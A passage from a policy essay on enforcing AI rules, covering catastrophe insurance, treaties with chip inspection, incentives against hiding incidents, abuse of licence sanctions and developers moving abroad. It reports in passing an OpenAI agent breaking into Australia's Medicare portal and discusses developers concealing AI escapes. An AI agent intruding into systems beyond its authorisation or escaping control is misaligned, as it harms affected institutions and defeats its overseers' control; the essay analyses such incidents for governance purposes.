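Compulsory insurance requires less money in advance. The owner of an American nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of cover and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, the cover and the pool provide about $16 billion. An insurer that can refuse cover has some of the power of a licensing authority, and it loses money if it approves a careless company. But insurers price most risks from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. The fee would give developers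 a reason to be careful every year, although the experts would disagree widely about how high it should be.

### Agreements between states

An agreement between countries could reduce the fear that enforcement at home helps competitors abroad. Bribery law offers a precedent. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, and they complained for two decades that European competitors could still do so legally. In 1997 the main industrial countries agreed to ban it together. But Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found in 2022 that only the United States and Switzerland were actively enforcing the ban, and the United States paused enforcement in 2025.

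An AI treaty would therefore need a way for each country to check that the others comply. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit the size of training runs and have inspectors track AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would rely on force, and that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This threat doesn't depend on courts, but misjudging a rival's progress could start a war.

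Less ambitious agreements could help too. Australia had no direct way to inspect the OpenAI laboratory whose agent broke into its Medicare portal. If the United States had promised to investigate such incidents and share the evidence, Australia would have had more leverage than a law passed in 2027 can give it.

### The costs of a stronger threat

Harsher sanctions may make companies hide their accidents. California's complaint against OpenAI uses incidents that the company had begun to disclose voluntarily, and other developers have probably noticed. American aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system. Pilots who report a violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal.

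An AI law could likewise punish concealment much more than the accident. If a reported escape cost a developer $100 million and a hidden one cost $1 billion if discovered, the developer would expect to save money by reporting whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above 10 percent. The federal mandate to report incidents immediately, announced in October, could serve as the reporting requirement, but Curi's account mentions no penalty for ignoring it.

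A quick and powerful sanction is also easier to abuse. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and some people suspected the same motive behind the June export order. A president who could suspend a developer's licence at will might use that power to reward friends or to demand models without safety limits. Even an agency designed to be independent may work closely with the White House: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Published standards and a fast appeal to a judge would make abuse harder, though they would slow the sanction somewhat. A sanction also deters better when a company can avoid it by obeying a clear rule.

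Finally, developers might move abroad to avoid sanctions, but few countries could quickly offer enough chips, electricity, investors and skilled staff, and the Commerce Department would probably treat sending a model's weights overseas as an export. A company that moved would still want American and European customers, whose governments could bar its products. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. A developer is more likely to keep its headquarters where they are and run its riskiest tests in a data centre in a more permissive country. To prevent that, the rules would have to apply to everything the company does, wherever its computers are.
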